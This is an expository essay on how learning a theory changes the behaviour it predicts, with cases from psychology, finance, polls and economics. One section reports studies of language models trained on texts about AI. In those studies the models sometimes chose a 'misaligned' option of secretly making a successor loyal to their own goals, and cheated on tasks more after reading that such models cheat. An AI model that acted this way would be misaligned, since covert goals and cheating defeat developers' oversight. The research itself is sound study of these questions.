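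Orne thought that volunteers want the study to succeed, and so tend to behave in ways that confirm what they take to be the hypothesis. He used only three or four people in each group and called the work highly informal. The addition task shows only that people follow instructions. Better evidence comes from an earlier study of his, in which the predicted effect appeared only in subjects who could state the hypothesis. But they might have worked it out from their own behavior.

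To deal with this objection, Orne proposed describing the procedure to similar people who would not take part, and asking them what they thought the experiment was for and how they would have responded. If their imagined responses match the real ones, the cues may be enough to explain the result. He also had people who couldn't be hypnotised pretend that they were. An experimenter who didn't know who was pretending then tested both groups. Anything the pretenders can do as well as the hypnotised subjects might be due to the cues. Neither method proves that the cues were responsible, since people can imitate an effect that is real in others.

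A third study varied the cues on purpose. Psychologists had reported that people became disturbed after hours with little to see or hear. Orne and Karl Scheibe put subjects in a well-lit room for four hours with comfortable chairs, iced water and a sandwich, but kept features of the earlier experiments, including release forms and a red panic button. Ten control subjects spent four hours in the same room without the button, and knew that they were controls. The groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures. Chance would produce overall differences this large no more than about once in a thousand experiments. The room can't explain the differences, because both groups used the same one. But the study doesn't show whether the missing button or the controls' knowledge of their role mattered more.

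Orne suspected that cues influence subjects most when they convey an experiment's purpose effectively but not obviously. If subjects become fully aware of what the experimenter wants, they may bias their responses in the opposite direction in an effort to be honest. A tester therefore can't correct for a leaked hypothesis by subtracting a fixed amount from the result, and may not even know whether to subtract or add.

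### Tests that work on informed subjects

Michelson recounts that in 1995 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a "non-oxymoron criterion", which says researchers should be confident that their design can test a theory even when the subjects know it. In particular, subjects should not be able to confirm or refute the theory at will. Dacey had feared that some economic theories might be untestable because nobody can see which theory a subject has adopted. Luce's criterion gives more reason for hope because it applies to the design of the test, so a theory that can't be tested with one design may still be testable with another.

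Suppose a theory says that people who hear a list of words remember the beginning and end better than the middle. A subject who has read about the theory can make her results support it by withholding some of the middle words she remembers, or contradict it by withholding words from the beginning and end. If the psychologist pays her for every word she recalls, she loses money either way. Luce recommended this kind of design, in which it "behooves the subjects to reveal their true preferences", or in this case their true memories.

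But payment doesn't stop her from using the theory. If she knows that people tend to forget the middle of a list, she may repeat the middle words to herself, and payment gives her a reason to. She then honestly reports everything she remembers, and the predicted gap disappears. The theory might still be right about people who have never heard of it.

### Distorted answers and changed people

Michelson bases his account of "reflexive measurement" on the philosopher James Woodward's distinction between data and phenomena. Phenomena are fairly stable features of the world that a theory might explain, and data are the evidence for them. A psychologist's subject can spoil the data by hiding words, or change the phenomenon being measured by rehearsing them. A measurement is reflexive, in Michelson's sense, when people's awareness of it affects the data, the phenomenon or both. Most of his cases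 are observation effects, but the distinction also applies when people know the theory.

Michelson's example of distorted data is the 2020 US census. Before the count, President Trump repeatedly spoke of adding a citizenship question, and Michelson thinks this probably discouraged Hispanic residents from taking part. He says their response rate was more than three times lower than in 2010, but the figures he relies on are estimates of the net undercount, the share of people the census missed after allowing for those it counted twice. That share rose from 1.54 percent to 4.99 percent. The pandemic also disrupted the count, so the remarks may explain only part of the increase. Avoiding a census changes the record of people but doesn't make them older or poorer.

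Michelson's example of a changed phenomenon is the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which the psychologist Philip Zimbardo had volunteers play prisoners and guards. He planned to run it for one or two weeks but stopped after a few days because some guards had become sadistic and some prisoners were breaking down. The example isn't ideal, because Zimbardo set up the prison to study its effects on people, and didn't cause them accidentally by measuring something. A clearer case is a dieter who has to weigh herself every morning for a study. If she eats less because of what the scales show, she really does lose weight, and the researcher learns little about people who don't weigh themselves.

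Statisticians often correct for a biased instrument by estimating the average error and subtracting it. Michelson objects that this assumes the measurement has shifted everyone's answer by the same amount. If employees know that their manager will read a survey and each overstates their job satisfaction by one point, subtracting a point corrects the average. But if the unhappiest employees don't reply, the average will be too high even though everyone who replies may answer honestly. Adjusting the existing answers can't show how the missing employees would have replied, though a follow-up survey of them might.

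He therefore recommends designing measurements so that people do best by telling the truth, and calls such measurements "reflexively optimal". This remedies only distorted data. If the researcher pays the dieter to report her weight accurately, he gets the correct weight of someone who has been weighing herself every day. To find out what she would have weighed without the daily weighing, he needs a comparison group that he weighs only at the beginning and end. Researchers can also wait until people stop noticing the measurement. Michelson mentions evidence that observers affect the behaviour of capuchin monkeys, and that letting wild primates get used to observers can reduce the effect. But someone who has learned a theory may go on using it long after she has stopped noticing the psychologist.

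### Asking people who want to move the average

In Michelson's example of a truthful measurement, a statistician asks some of a building's occupants what temperature they would like, to estimate the average preference. Each person wants the estimate to be as close as possible to his own answer. Suppose the true preferences of five people are 18, 19, 20, 22 and 26 degrees.

The mean is 21. If the statistician uses the mean, the person who likes 26 can do better by exaggerating. The other four answers add up to 79, so if he says 51, the total is 130 and the mean is exactly 26. If the form accepts nothing above 30, he can still raise the mean to 21.8 by answering 30. He has to know how the statistician will use his answer, but he doesn't have to know any theory about building temperatures.

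Suppose she announces that she will instead use the median, the middle answer when she puts them in order, which is 20. If the same person says 30 or 51, his answer is still the highest, so the median stays at 20. He can change it only by answering below 20, which would lower it and leave him worse off. Someone who likes 18 can only raise it, which would leave her worse off too. The person in the middle already has the result she wants, so nobody can gain by lying, whatever the others say.

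With the median, the statistician gets honest answers but a less accurate estimate. She wanted to estimate the mean, which was 21, and the median is a whole degree too low because one person likes it much warmer than the rest. The exaggerated answer of 30 would have put the mean off by only 0.8. So the median is a good substitute for the mean when preferences are spread evenly around the middle, or when people can exaggerate a great deal.

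Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016) prove in *Truthful Univariate Estimators* that some truthful estimators of the mean are more accurate than the median when the population is symmetric. For populations that may be asymmetric but whose values are bounded, they find the truthful estimators with the best worst-case performance and prove that these also outperform the median. One truthful alternative is to add some fixed numbers to the list before anyone answers, then take the median. If the statistician adds 21 and 23, the middle of the seven numbers is 21. Nobody can gain by lying, for the same reason as before. But she has to choose the numbers in advance, so she needs some idea of what people like before she asks them.

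The result also depends on what people want. A resident who fears that the government will use the census to deport him doesn't care how close the average is to his own answer, and switching from the mean to the median gives him no reason to reply. Michelson adds that the approach assumes people know how the statistician will process their answers and can work out what would benefit them.

### What each remedy costs

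The simplest way to prevent subjects from responding to a theory is to use people who don't know it. The psychologist Kenneth Gergen, who thought of social psychology as a kind of history, wrote in 1973 that naive subjects allow researchers to test theories in "an uncontaminated way". But keeping subjects naive often means deceiving them, which becomes a bigger problem as more people learn how psychologists work. One of Orne's subjects told him that "Psychologists always lie!", and Orne found that students often distrusted even an honest experimenter. Researchers also have trouble checking that subjects really are naive. If a subject admits to having guessed the hypothesis, his results can't be used, so both he and the experimenter have a reason not to pursue the question. Orne recommended asking open questions, refusing to accept "I don't know", and having the interview done by someone who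 hasn't seen how the subject behaved.

An economist who can't choose his subjects can seal his forecast. He writes down his forecast of next season's wheat price, leaves it with a notary, and opens it after the harvest. Growers can't respond to the forecast, so the private probabilities apply, and he can't change it afterwards. But the growers lose a forecast that might have helped them, and sealing a forecast of a bank failure or an epidemic could do serious harm. Sealing the forecast also doesn't hide the theory, and growers who know the theory may be able to work out the forecast themselves.

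In randomised disclosure, the investigator tells the theory only to a randomly chosen group of subjects, which gives her evidence about both people who know the theory and people who don't. But she needs more subjects, and she has to keep the informed ones from talking to the rest. Telling people the theory also gives them a strong hint about what she expects. To separate belief in the theory from a wish to please her, she could have someone with no visible connection to the experiment tell them about it weeks earlier. She should also avoid telling the uninformed subjects that they are a control group, because people who know this sometimes try harder to compensate.

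In a market, comparing the two groups can fail for another reason. Suppose all the growers would have expected a price of 12, and the economist gives half of them a forecast of 6, which they believe. The price rises from 6 to 7.5 for everybody, because both groups sell in the same market. If he compares the prices they receive, he will find no difference and may conclude that the forecast had no effect. He could instead compare how much they plant, or randomise whole markets that don't trade with one another. He would also need to give everyone the forecast in some of those markets, because the price is 9 when all the growers believe it. He can calculate 9 from 7.5 if the response is linear, but not if many people change their minds at the same point, as Scriven's voters do at 50 percent.

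Paying subjects for truthful answers works even if they all know the theory, which makes it the closest of these remedies to what Luce wanted. The payment has to outweigh whatever else a subject might gain by lying, including the satisfaction of proving a psychologist wrong. Payment can also change the behaviour under study. A researcher can't pay people for being generous if he wants to know how generous they are without a reward. In the free rider experiments, where the economics students contributed so little, participants were already dividing real money. If the students' training had made them less generous, a larger sum would not have shown what they would have given without that training.

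The best choice therefore depends on whether people will know the theory when someone uses it. A psychologist who wants to understand how memory works in people who never think about it should recruit naive subjects. A ministry that plans to publish a wheat forecast every spring needs to know what growers do after reading it, so it should test the forecast on growers who have read it.

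## Measured effects of learning a theory

Several researchers have compared people who know a theory or forecast with people who don't, or compared a market before and after a theory became known. The largest body of data comes from finance, where many readers of a published theory have money at stake and market prices reflect their trades.

### Share returns after publication

Finance journals have reported many characteristics that seem to predict which shares will do well. For example, shares that have risen over the past year have tended to keep rising for some months. Investors who believe such a finding and trade on it can weaken the pattern, as with the imaginary theory that shares rise every Friday.

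McLean and Pontiff (2016) set out to measure this effect in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, using 97 characteristics from 80 published studies. For each characteristic, they calculated the monthly return from buying the fifth of shares that should do best and selling short the fifth that should do worst. (A short seller sells borrowed shares and profits if the price falls.) They then compared returns in the years the original study covered, the years between the end of its data and its publication, and the years after publication.

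The middle period, which lasted 56 months on average, makes it possible to separate learning from statistical bias. Researchers who try enough characteristics will find some that predicted returns by chance. Those characteristics should stop predicting returns as soon as the original data end, whether or not anyone has read the study, whereas most investors learn of the finding only when it is published. A third possibility is that some shares earn more because they are riskier. In that case, publication should change nothing, since investors who learn about the higher return still won't want the extra risk.

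The average return was 0.582 percent a month in the original data. It was 0.150 percentage points (26 percent) lower in the middle period and 0.337 points (58 percent) lower after publication. The difference between the two drops, 32 percent of the original return, is the estimated effect of publication. McLean and Pontiff consider this a lower limit, because some traders read working papers before a journal publishes them. In a 2013 draft that covered 82 characteristics, they had put the two drops at about 10 and 35 percent. The estimates of luck (the first drop) and of the total decline (the second) changed a lot between versions, but the difference between them changed less, from 25 percent to 32.

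Cheaper trading and the growth of hedge funds over the same decades could also explain the lower returns. McLean and Pontiff checked this by comparing each characteristic with the others in the same month. Returns then fell by 0.179 percentage points after the original sample ended and by 0.310 points after publication. The difference of 0.131 points, about 23 percent of the original return, is the effect of publication. It is smaller than the headline 32 percent but still substantial.

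The timing fits less well. Returns did not fall in the first year after the original data ended, although any part of them due to chance should have disappeared immediately. In the first two years after publication, they stayed at about the level they had already fallen to beforehand, and they fell further only in the third. Returns therefore show no clear drop at publication, though traders may be slow to read journals and estimates for single years are imprecise.

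Changes in trading are better evidence. After publication, trading in the relevant shares increased, and short sellers concentrated more on the shares with poor predicted returns. Returns from a newly published characteristic also became more correlated with returns from characteristics already published, and less correlated with returns from unpublished ones. One would expect this if the same traders were acting on the published characteristics.

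The result may not hold everywhere. In a 2020 study of 39 countries, Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller looked for the same decline and found a reliable one only in the United States. Publication evidently leads to a decline only when traders have the money and the means to act on the published findings.

These traders only have to expect that a characteristic will keep predicting returns, whether or not they accept any explanation of why it does. But their response still depends on the study's content, because they use it to decide which shares to buy and which to sell.

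### Option prices and the Black–Scholes formula

An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a price fixed in advance. In 1973, the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost. It uses the asset's current price, the price fixed in the contract, the time left, the interest rate, and the asset's volatility, which is how much its price fluctuates. Anyone can look up the first four, but not the volatility, so researchers test the formula by working out what volatility would produce each option's market price. If the formula is right, that volatility should be the same for all options on the same asset.

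Suppose a share costs 100, the interest rate is zero, and an option gives the right to sell the share for 80 in a year. The formula prices this option at about 1.2 if volatility is 20 percent and about 3.5 if it is 30 percent. If other options on the share imply a volatility of 20 percent but traders pay 3.5 for this one, market prices don't fit the formula.

The Chicago Board Options Exchange also opened in 1973, and over the next decade or so its prices came to fit the formula well. In 1987 the economist Stephen Ross called option pricing "the most successful theory not only in finance, but in all of economics" (quoted in MacKenzie, *An Equation and Its Worlds*, 2003). In *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argued that the theory succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it for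 arbitrage, not because it had discovered a pattern that already existed. Traders bought options priced below the formula's values and sold those priced above them. Such trades push prices towards the formula's values.

The fit ended with the stock market crash of October 1987. Some large investors had been using the formula for "portfolio insurance", a way of imitating an option to sell when they could not buy one. It required them to sell more and more share-index futures as prices fell. Today in the Markets recounts that this was sensible for a few users but dangerous when many did it at once, because their sales drove prices down and forced them to sell again. When the economist Mark Rubinstein repeated his tests of the formula after the crash, he found a systematic discrepancy known as the volatility skew. In the example above, traders would now pay more than 1.2 for the right to sell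 at 80, because it protects them against another crash.

MacKenzie (2006) uses "counterperformativity" to mean that using a theory makes the economy less like the theory. He says the term applies to the crash only if portfolio insurance made it worse. Even if it did, traders who have just lived through a crash have good reason to pay more for protection, whatever caused it. The skew therefore doesn't show that the theory undermined itself.

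The earlier movement towards the formula also has a rival explanation. If the formula gave roughly correct option values, traders might have approached its prices by trial and error as trading became easier. In 2006, Lyndon Moore and Steve Juh reported that investors on the Johannesburg exchange between 1909 and 1922 already seemed to grasp intuitively, without a formula, what determines an option's value. MacKenzie and Millo studied one exchange, and there was no similar exchange without the formula to compare it with.

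It is also unclear how strong the claim that people "perform" economics is meant to be. Healy (2006) points out that economies consist of what people do, so in a weak sense people perform all economics, which is too trivial to be interesting. The strongest version is what MacKenzie calls the "crude claim" that any formula would have worked if people with enough authority had proposed it. But a badly wrong formula would have lost its users money, and they would have given it up. The history fits a more modest view, that the formula was accurate enough to use and that using it made it more accurate for a time.

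The evidence is about whether traders use the formula, which they can do without believing it. A trader can follow it because his employer requires it or because everyone he deals with does. Traders still use it to convert prices into volatilities, although the skew contradicts one of its assumptions.

### A lecture on why bystanders don't help

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley held that people are less likely to help a stranger when others are present. Each person assumes that someone else will act, takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, and fears looking foolish. If people who learn the theory resist these tendencies, its prediction could become false for them.

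InThinking's *Beaman et al (1978)* describes an experiment in which Arthur Beaman and his colleagues tested this idea on 80 psychology students. Twenty students watched a film about the theory, 20 heard a lecture on it, 20 heard a lecture on obesity and emotion, and 20 did none of these. Two weeks later, each student came in for what seemed to be an unrelated study and found a man lying on the floor. A woman secretly working for the experimenters stood by and did nothing. Of the students who had learned the theory, 42.5 percent helped, compared with 25 percent of the others.

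The design deals with some obvious objections. The obesity lecture made no difference, so attending a lecture was not enough. The delay and the false purpose of the second visit made it harder for students to guess what the experimenters expected, and the researchers excluded three who suspected a connection. But the difference is between 17 of 40 students and 10 of 40, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten.

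The lecture might also have worked by reminding students that they ought to help. To rule this out, the experimenters would have needed another group that heard an appeal to help strangers but nothing about bystanders.

A more serious gap is that every student in this experiment was in company, while the theory predicts a difference between people in company and people who are alone. If the lecture would have made students who were alone more helpful by the same amount, that difference would remain and the theory would be just as accurate. Beaman's result suggests that students became more helpful, but it doesn't show that they became less subject to the bystander effect.

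### Does economics make people less cooperative?

A long dispute began when Marwell and Ames found that economics graduate students contributed little in free rider experiments. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan asked whether exposure to the model of self-interested behaviour common in economics makes people more self-interested. In their prisoner's dilemma games, about 60 percent of economics students defected, compared with 39 percent of other students. In *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* (1996), Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen replied that researchers should watch what people do outside games. They left stamped envelopes containing cash in classrooms, as if someone had lost them. Students in economics classes sent back 56 percent of the envelopes, while students in other classes sent back 31 percent.

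Comparing economics students with other students doesn't show what economics does to people, since students choose their subjects. The psychologist Adam Grant describes a study of more than 28,000 Swiss students who could donate to a fund for students in need. Among economics students, 62 percent gave at least once, compared with 69 percent of others. But a gap already existed before their first lecture, when 71 percent of future economics students gave, compared with 75 percent of others. If the two gaps are comparable, selection accounts for four of the seven percentage points. Teaching might have added the rest, or less generous students might have been more likely to stay in economics.

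*Does Economics Make you Selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2019) listed three ways in which teaching economics could affect students' selfishness. Students might come to see people as the economic model depicts them, find in it an excuse for selfishness, or adjust their values to suit a subject they have already chosen. The published study, *Does studying economics make you selfish?* (Girardi and colleagues, 2024), used a method called difference-in-differences. It compared how students changed between the start and end of a course with how students who had not taken it changed over the same period, which cancels out differences that existed at the start. The study covered four intermediate microeconomics courses with different content and found no discernible effect on how selfishly students behaved in experiments.

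They also found no discernible effect on how selfish students thought other people were. This limits what the study shows about reflexivity. If the courses didn't change what students believed about people, the unchanged behaviour isn't evidence that such beliefs have no effect. Students on an intermediate course had also usually encountered the standard model already, so any change might have happened a year earlier.

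In *The Cascade Identity*, Bengtsson and Engström (2026) used a Swedish lottery that decides which applicants at the margin get into an oversubscribed university programme, so chance separates otherwise similar people. To estimate the effect of admission, they divided the lottery's effect on charitable giving by its effect on admission. Admission to business studies had zero effect on the marginal student's giving, compared with studying her next choice of subject. They also found that expanding business education would increase giving overall, because students who move into it free places in other fields for people who would otherwise not study at all. That second result concerns university places and provides little evidence about the effects of learning economic theory.

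The Swedish design controls for selection better than the others, but business students learn accounting and marketing as well as economics, and giving to charity differs from cooperating with a stranger. If a belief in universal selfishness makes people wary of being exploited, it could change how they play a prisoner's dilemma without changing how much they donate.

In *Self-interested behaviour as a social norm* (2020), 462 participants at the London School of Economics and 344 recruited online each played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, described in one of three terminologies. They thought they had a new opponent each round, but a computer chose the opponent's moves at random. Participants with a background in economics cooperated less often than others, and describing the game in economic terms made a difference of about the same size. The wording affected both groups similarly.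 Participants could not have learned a theory from a few words in the instructions, so the terms presumably suggested what kind of behaviour suited the situation. This could explain some of the gap between economists and others in earlier experiments, if economics students were quicker to see the game as a business problem.

Taken together, the recent studies give little support to the view that a course in economics makes people selfish. They do not settle what happens to people who really come to believe that everyone else is selfish.

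### Polls and election forecasts

A poll describes a group that its readers often belong to, and experimenters can easily change the reported figures. For *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, Rothschild and Malhotra (2014) surveyed 234 Americans online. They asked how likely each person would be to vote for three policies: reducing troop levels in Afghanistan, more free trade agreements, and public financing of elections. Later in the survey, they gave each person a figure for the percentage of Americans who supported each policy, then asked again. The figure was a random number between 20 and 80, but they presented it as an average of the best available polls. They revealed the true figures at the end.

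Raising the stated figure from 20 to 80 percent increased people's own support by about 8 points on average. The effect was 13.5 points for free trade, 6.3 for Afghanistan and 3.5 for public financing, and only the free trade effect was statistically significant on its own. Free trade did not divide Americans by party at the time, and people were unsure what others thought about it. Across all three issues, people who began with strong opinions changed their views least.

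Rothschild and Malhotra measured effects that seem too small to produce "opinion cascades", in which a majority keeps growing because people see that it is a majority, although they conclude that polls can produce them. Support rose by 8 points for a change of 60 points in the support a poll reported, so the reaction function has a slope of about 0.14. If a faulty poll overstated support for a policy by 10 points, true support would rise by about 1.4 points, and an accurate poll that reported this rise would add only about 0.2 more. Even for free trade the slope is about 0.23, far below 1, the slope at which successive increases would stop shrinking.

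Later work is consistent with a small effect. In an experiment on issues such as refugees and vaccination, described on the European politics blog LSE EUROPP, people who saw a poll held much the same opinions as people who did not, and there was no sign of a feedback loop. But those who changed their view of what others thought about vaccination after seeing the poll also tended to move their own opinion towards the majority. Toff (2018), in *Exploring the effects of polls on public opinion*, found further evidence that reports of majority opinion can be self-reinforcing, but only under some conditions.

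In Rothschild and Malhotra's design, everyone heard about a poll and only the number differed, so the difference in responses must come from the number. But it need not come from believing the number. People who have just seen a high figure tend to give higher answers on a numerical scale even when they know the figure is irrelevant, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Respondents may also have guessed why they were asked the same question twice.

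In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes studied how election forecasts affect the decision to vote. In a national survey experiment, they described a hypothetical Senate race and told some people each candidate's expected share of the vote and others each candidate's chance of winning. A candidate expected to get 55 percent of the vote may have a chance of winning near 90 percent, and people who saw the chance of winning became more certain of the result. The researchers then had people play a game for money in which voting cost something but helped their own side to win. When the forecast gave one side a much better chance, people were less likely to pay to vote. Forecasts of vote share had no such clear effect.

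The experiment shows that the form of a forecast can matter as well as its content. A pollster who allows for the effect of publishing a vote share could still make a wrong forecast if newspapers convert the share into a probability. The effect on the result depends on who stays at home. If mostly the favourite's supporters do, the forecast tends to be self-defeating, but if both sides lose the same proportion of their voters, the favourite still wins by the same percentage. Real voters also have reasons to vote, such as a sense of duty, that are missing from a game played for small sums.

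### Language models that read about AI

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Those documents include many theories about how AI systems behave, found in everything from science fiction to research papers that warn of deception. A model trained on them might behave as the theories describe.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing four models that differed only in their training text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first was trained on ordinary text. For the second, the researchers removed documents about AI and unfavourable documents about other intelligent machines and beings. For the third, they added invented documents in which AI systems face a difficult choice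 and act badly, and for the fourth, invented documents in which the systems act well. The added documents made up about one percent of the text.

They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option, which the researchers call "misaligned". The second column covers topics on which they had written extra documents, and the third covers the rest.

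| What the model read | Topics in the added documents | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI systems acting badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI systems acting well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect, even on topics they did not cover. The evidence for self-fulfilling bad behaviour is weaker. A model that answered at random would choose the bad option half the time, so 51 percent doesn't indicate a general preference for it, and the documents about bad behaviour made no difference on other topics. Removing text about AI did reduce the rate of bad choices, but it removed neutral and favourable descriptions too, so we can't tell whether removing the negative ones caused the drop. Tice and colleagues could afford to train each version only once, so some of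 the smaller differences may be due to chance in training.

All the models then went through the same further training to make them helpful and safe. When the researchers also instructed them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about good behaviour chose the bad option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about bad behaviour now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so training a model on descriptions of a behaviour doesn't always make it more likely to behave that way. Tice and colleagues suggest that behaviour may be easier to correct with further training if the model has already learned to represent it.

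### Belief or imitation?

Two accounts fit these results. The model may learn from the documents that AI systems act well, take itself to be an AI system, and act accordingly. Or it may learn that in stories about an AI system facing a choice, the good option usually comes next, and continue the story that way. The success on new topics rules out memorised answers but fits both accounts, because a model can imitate a general pattern.

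Tice and colleagues describe the test as a measure of how the model predicts that an "AI assistant" will behave, which makes the model's predictions hard to separate from its behavior. A wheat grower can predict what growers will do and then do something else, but for a model that has only learned to continue text, predicting what an AI assistant would do is the same as doing it.

In 2025, Nathan Hu and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model on documents that discussed whether models of its kind cheat on tasks but contained no examples of cheating. The model cheated more after training on documents that said such models cheat, and less after training on documents that said they don't. With no examples to copy, it must have applied a general description to itself. This is closer to acting on a theory than copying examples would be, though the model could still have been playing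 the character described.

A sharper test would vary the model's goal. The homing missile counted as a reflexive subject only when its response depended on its goal as well as on the prediction. An experimenter could similarly tell a model that AI systems usually choose the first of two options, then reward it for being unpredictable. A model that uses the description to pursue its goal would stop favouring the first option, whereas one that merely imitates what it has read would keep choosing it. Tice and colleagues didn't vary the models' goals, so their experiment shows that theories about AI can change AI systems, but not that the systems act on beliefs about those theories.

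### How large, and in which direction?

The effects are on different scales, but one can still ask whether each made the theory or forecast fit better or worse.

| Subject | Comparison | Measured change | Fit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share returns | Before and after publication | Further fall of 23 to 32% of the original return | Worse |
| Option prices | Before and after traders adopted the formula | Closer to it until 1987, then further away | Better, then worse |
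| Bystanders | Lecture or film on the theory, or neither | 42.5% helped instead of 25% | Possibly worse |
| Economics teaching | Students who took a course and students who did not | None discernible | Unchanged |
| Policy polls | Stated support of 80% or 20% | 8 points more support | Slightly better |
| Language models | Extra text about AI acting well, or none | 9% bad choices instead of 45% | Better |

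Whether people move towards or away from a theory's predictions after learning it depends mostly on what they want, and little on whether the theory was true beforehand. Traders profit by acting before others do, so they remove the pattern they have read about. Someone unsure about free trade may take the majority's opinion as a guide and move towards it. Students who learn why bystanders fail to help may not want to be like them.

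In the human studies that measured the size of the effect, learning a theory changed behavior only partly. After publication, 42 percent of the original share returns remained, and more than half of the students who knew about the bystander effect still didn't help. The large effect on language models came from documents that the researchers wrote to match the test, about 2,800 for each question in the first group of topics, which is far more than people usually read about a theory of their own behavior.

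Rothschild and Malhotra come closest to isolating the effect of content, because they changed only the number, though they didn't check whether people believed it. Tice and colleagues also varied content, using matched documents about good and bad behaviour, but it is doubtful whether their models have beliefs about it. Girardi and colleagues measured a relevant belief and found that the teaching had not changed it. Stock traders' choice of shares is good evidence that they accepted particular findings, but nobody randomly chose which findings to publish. To isolate the effect of belief, an experiment would have to give people different versions of a theory at random, check which version they came to believe, and observe what they did when the versions called for different actions.

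## Proposed epistemologies for reflexive subjects

To measure these effects, researchers used comparison groups, price records and statistics, much as they would to test a fertiliser. Several philosophers and social scientists think that studying subjects who can learn a theory requires something more, such as different standards of success or a different kind of knowledge. We can use the wheat forecast to compare their proposals. An economist knows that the price will be 6 if growers keep expecting last year's 12. The questions for each proposal are whether he should publish that figure and, if he does and the price comes out at 9, what has failed.

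### One method for every science

Popper named the Oedipus effect but saw no need for a separate method to deal with it. Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle*, describes Popper's view in order to reject it. Popper held that natural and social scientists should use the same methods and meet the same criteria, a doctrine he called the unity of method. In his scheme, a scientist deduces a prediction from a general law and particular conditions. Correct predictions can never prove the law, but one failed prediction refutes it if the conditions were as stated. Popper wrote in his autobiography that he had once thought the Oedipus effect distinguished the social sciences from the natural sciences, but had changed his mind because expectations help to fulfil themselves in biology too.

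For wheat, the law is that the price will be 12 − 0.5P when growers expect a price of P. Their expectation is one of the law's initial conditions. If they expect 12, the law predicts a price of 6. Publishing that forecast changes their expectation to 6, and the law then predicts 9, so a price of 9 supports the law. The economist's mistake was to assume that growers would still expect 12 after he published his forecast.

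The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended this position in *The Structure of Science* (1961), treating people's knowledge of a theory as one more variable in a conditional law. Buck thought that reflexive predictions were peculiar to human affairs but not a serious obstacle to studying human affairs. On this view, the economist should publish a forecast of 8. If the actual price is different, he is wrong about either the slope or how many growers believe him, and he can find out which by asking the growers what price they expected.

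This reply also gives him an excuse, since he can explain any price by saying that growers must have held the expectations that would produce it. He can use the excuse honestly only if he measures their expectations separately, before the harvest, so that their answers can contradict him.

### Soros and the human uncertainty principle

Soros, an investor who had Popper as his tutor at the London School of Economics, thinks the problem is more fundamental than a missing variable. He starts from two principles, fallibility and reflexivity. Fallibility means that people's overall view of a situation they take part in is always biased or inconsistent, even if they know many facts about it. Reflexivity, in his sense, means that these imperfect views affect the situation through people's actions. This covers more than responses to theories, since it includes the effects of an investor's hunch about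 a single company.

He explains the difficulty by distinguishing two functions of thinking. People use the cognitive function to try to understand the world, and what he calls the manipulative function to try to change it to suit themselves. When someone says that it is raining, only the weather determines whether the statement is true. When someone says "I love you", the other person's reply may change what the speaker feels, and so whether the statement is true. The facts are then not an independent test of the statement, because the statement helped to produce them. Similarly, a company whose shares are overpriced can issue new ones at the high price and so improve its earnings per share, at least for a while, which makes the price look justified.

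Soros calls the two principles together the human uncertainty principle. He means uncertainty in the economist Frank Knight's sense: nobody knows the probabilities of the outcomes, and perhaps not even what the outcomes are. Many human errors, such as those that cause road accidents, follow regular statistics, so he doesn't claim that all human behaviour is uncertain in this sense.

He argues that no single test can refute a social theory as cleanly as Popper's scheme requires. To repeat a test, a scientist has to repeat its conditions. If she counts what people think among those conditions, she can only infer those thoughts from what people say and do. If she leaves them out, people may think quite different things under the same outward conditions, and so the results may differ.

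Soros's second argument, about incentives, is harder to answer. A false social theory can succeed for a time because people believe it, whereas an aeroplane built on a false theory won't fly, however many people believe the theory. Soros remarks that the alchemists were wrong to try their incantations on metals when they could have succeeded in the financial markets. If theories are judged by whether their predictions come true, and persuasion can make them come true, scientists have a reason to become more persuasive instead of more accurate.

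Soros therefore proposes to give up the unity of method. He offers this as a "methodological convention" rather than an established truth. Under this convention, nobody would expect social scientists to match the results of physics by using its methods, and social scientists could not claim the authority of physics. They would make generalisations about particular times and places, and would openly allow for uncertainty that they can't express as probabilities. The wheat economist could still publish, but as a participant in the market. He would present his formula as a claim about these growers in these years, and would not be surprised if it failed after ten seasons.

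The dilemma about testing is weaker than it looks. Scientists in every field infer things they can't observe, and an investigator can infer what growers think by asking them, seeing how much seed they buy, or giving different forecasts to different groups. Her inference may be uncertain, as is a physicist's inference from a track in a detector to a particle.

A better case for Soros depends on whether publication changes the law or only the conditions. He points out that the invention of the aeroplane changed what people could do but did not change the laws of aerodynamics. If growers simply believe the forecast, publishing it is like building an aeroplane, since the price is still 12 − 0.5P. But if they also learn the formula and reason about one another, a forecast of P leads to a price of 6 + 0.25P, as explained earlier. The economist's own teaching has then made his law about responses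 to his forecasts false. A defender of Popper can answer that a deeper law survives, since the price is still 12 minus half of whatever growers actually expect. He can look for a deeper law each time, but has no guarantee of finding one. Argument alone cannot settle this, because it depends on how people revise their ways of thinking.

Soros also says that without fallibility there would be no reflexivity, but this is wrong for reflexivity that concerns theories. Depositors who understand bank runs perfectly still have reason to join one, and their correct belief helps make the forecast of a run true.

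His convention is also a smaller break than it sounds. He admits that it leaves open which methods social scientists should use. He still uses empirical testing to decide whether a theory is scientific, though his criterion is less strict than Popper's. He also compares his own theory with a rival on the same facts, as scientists ordinarily do, and claims that it explains and predicts financial events better than the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect the available information.

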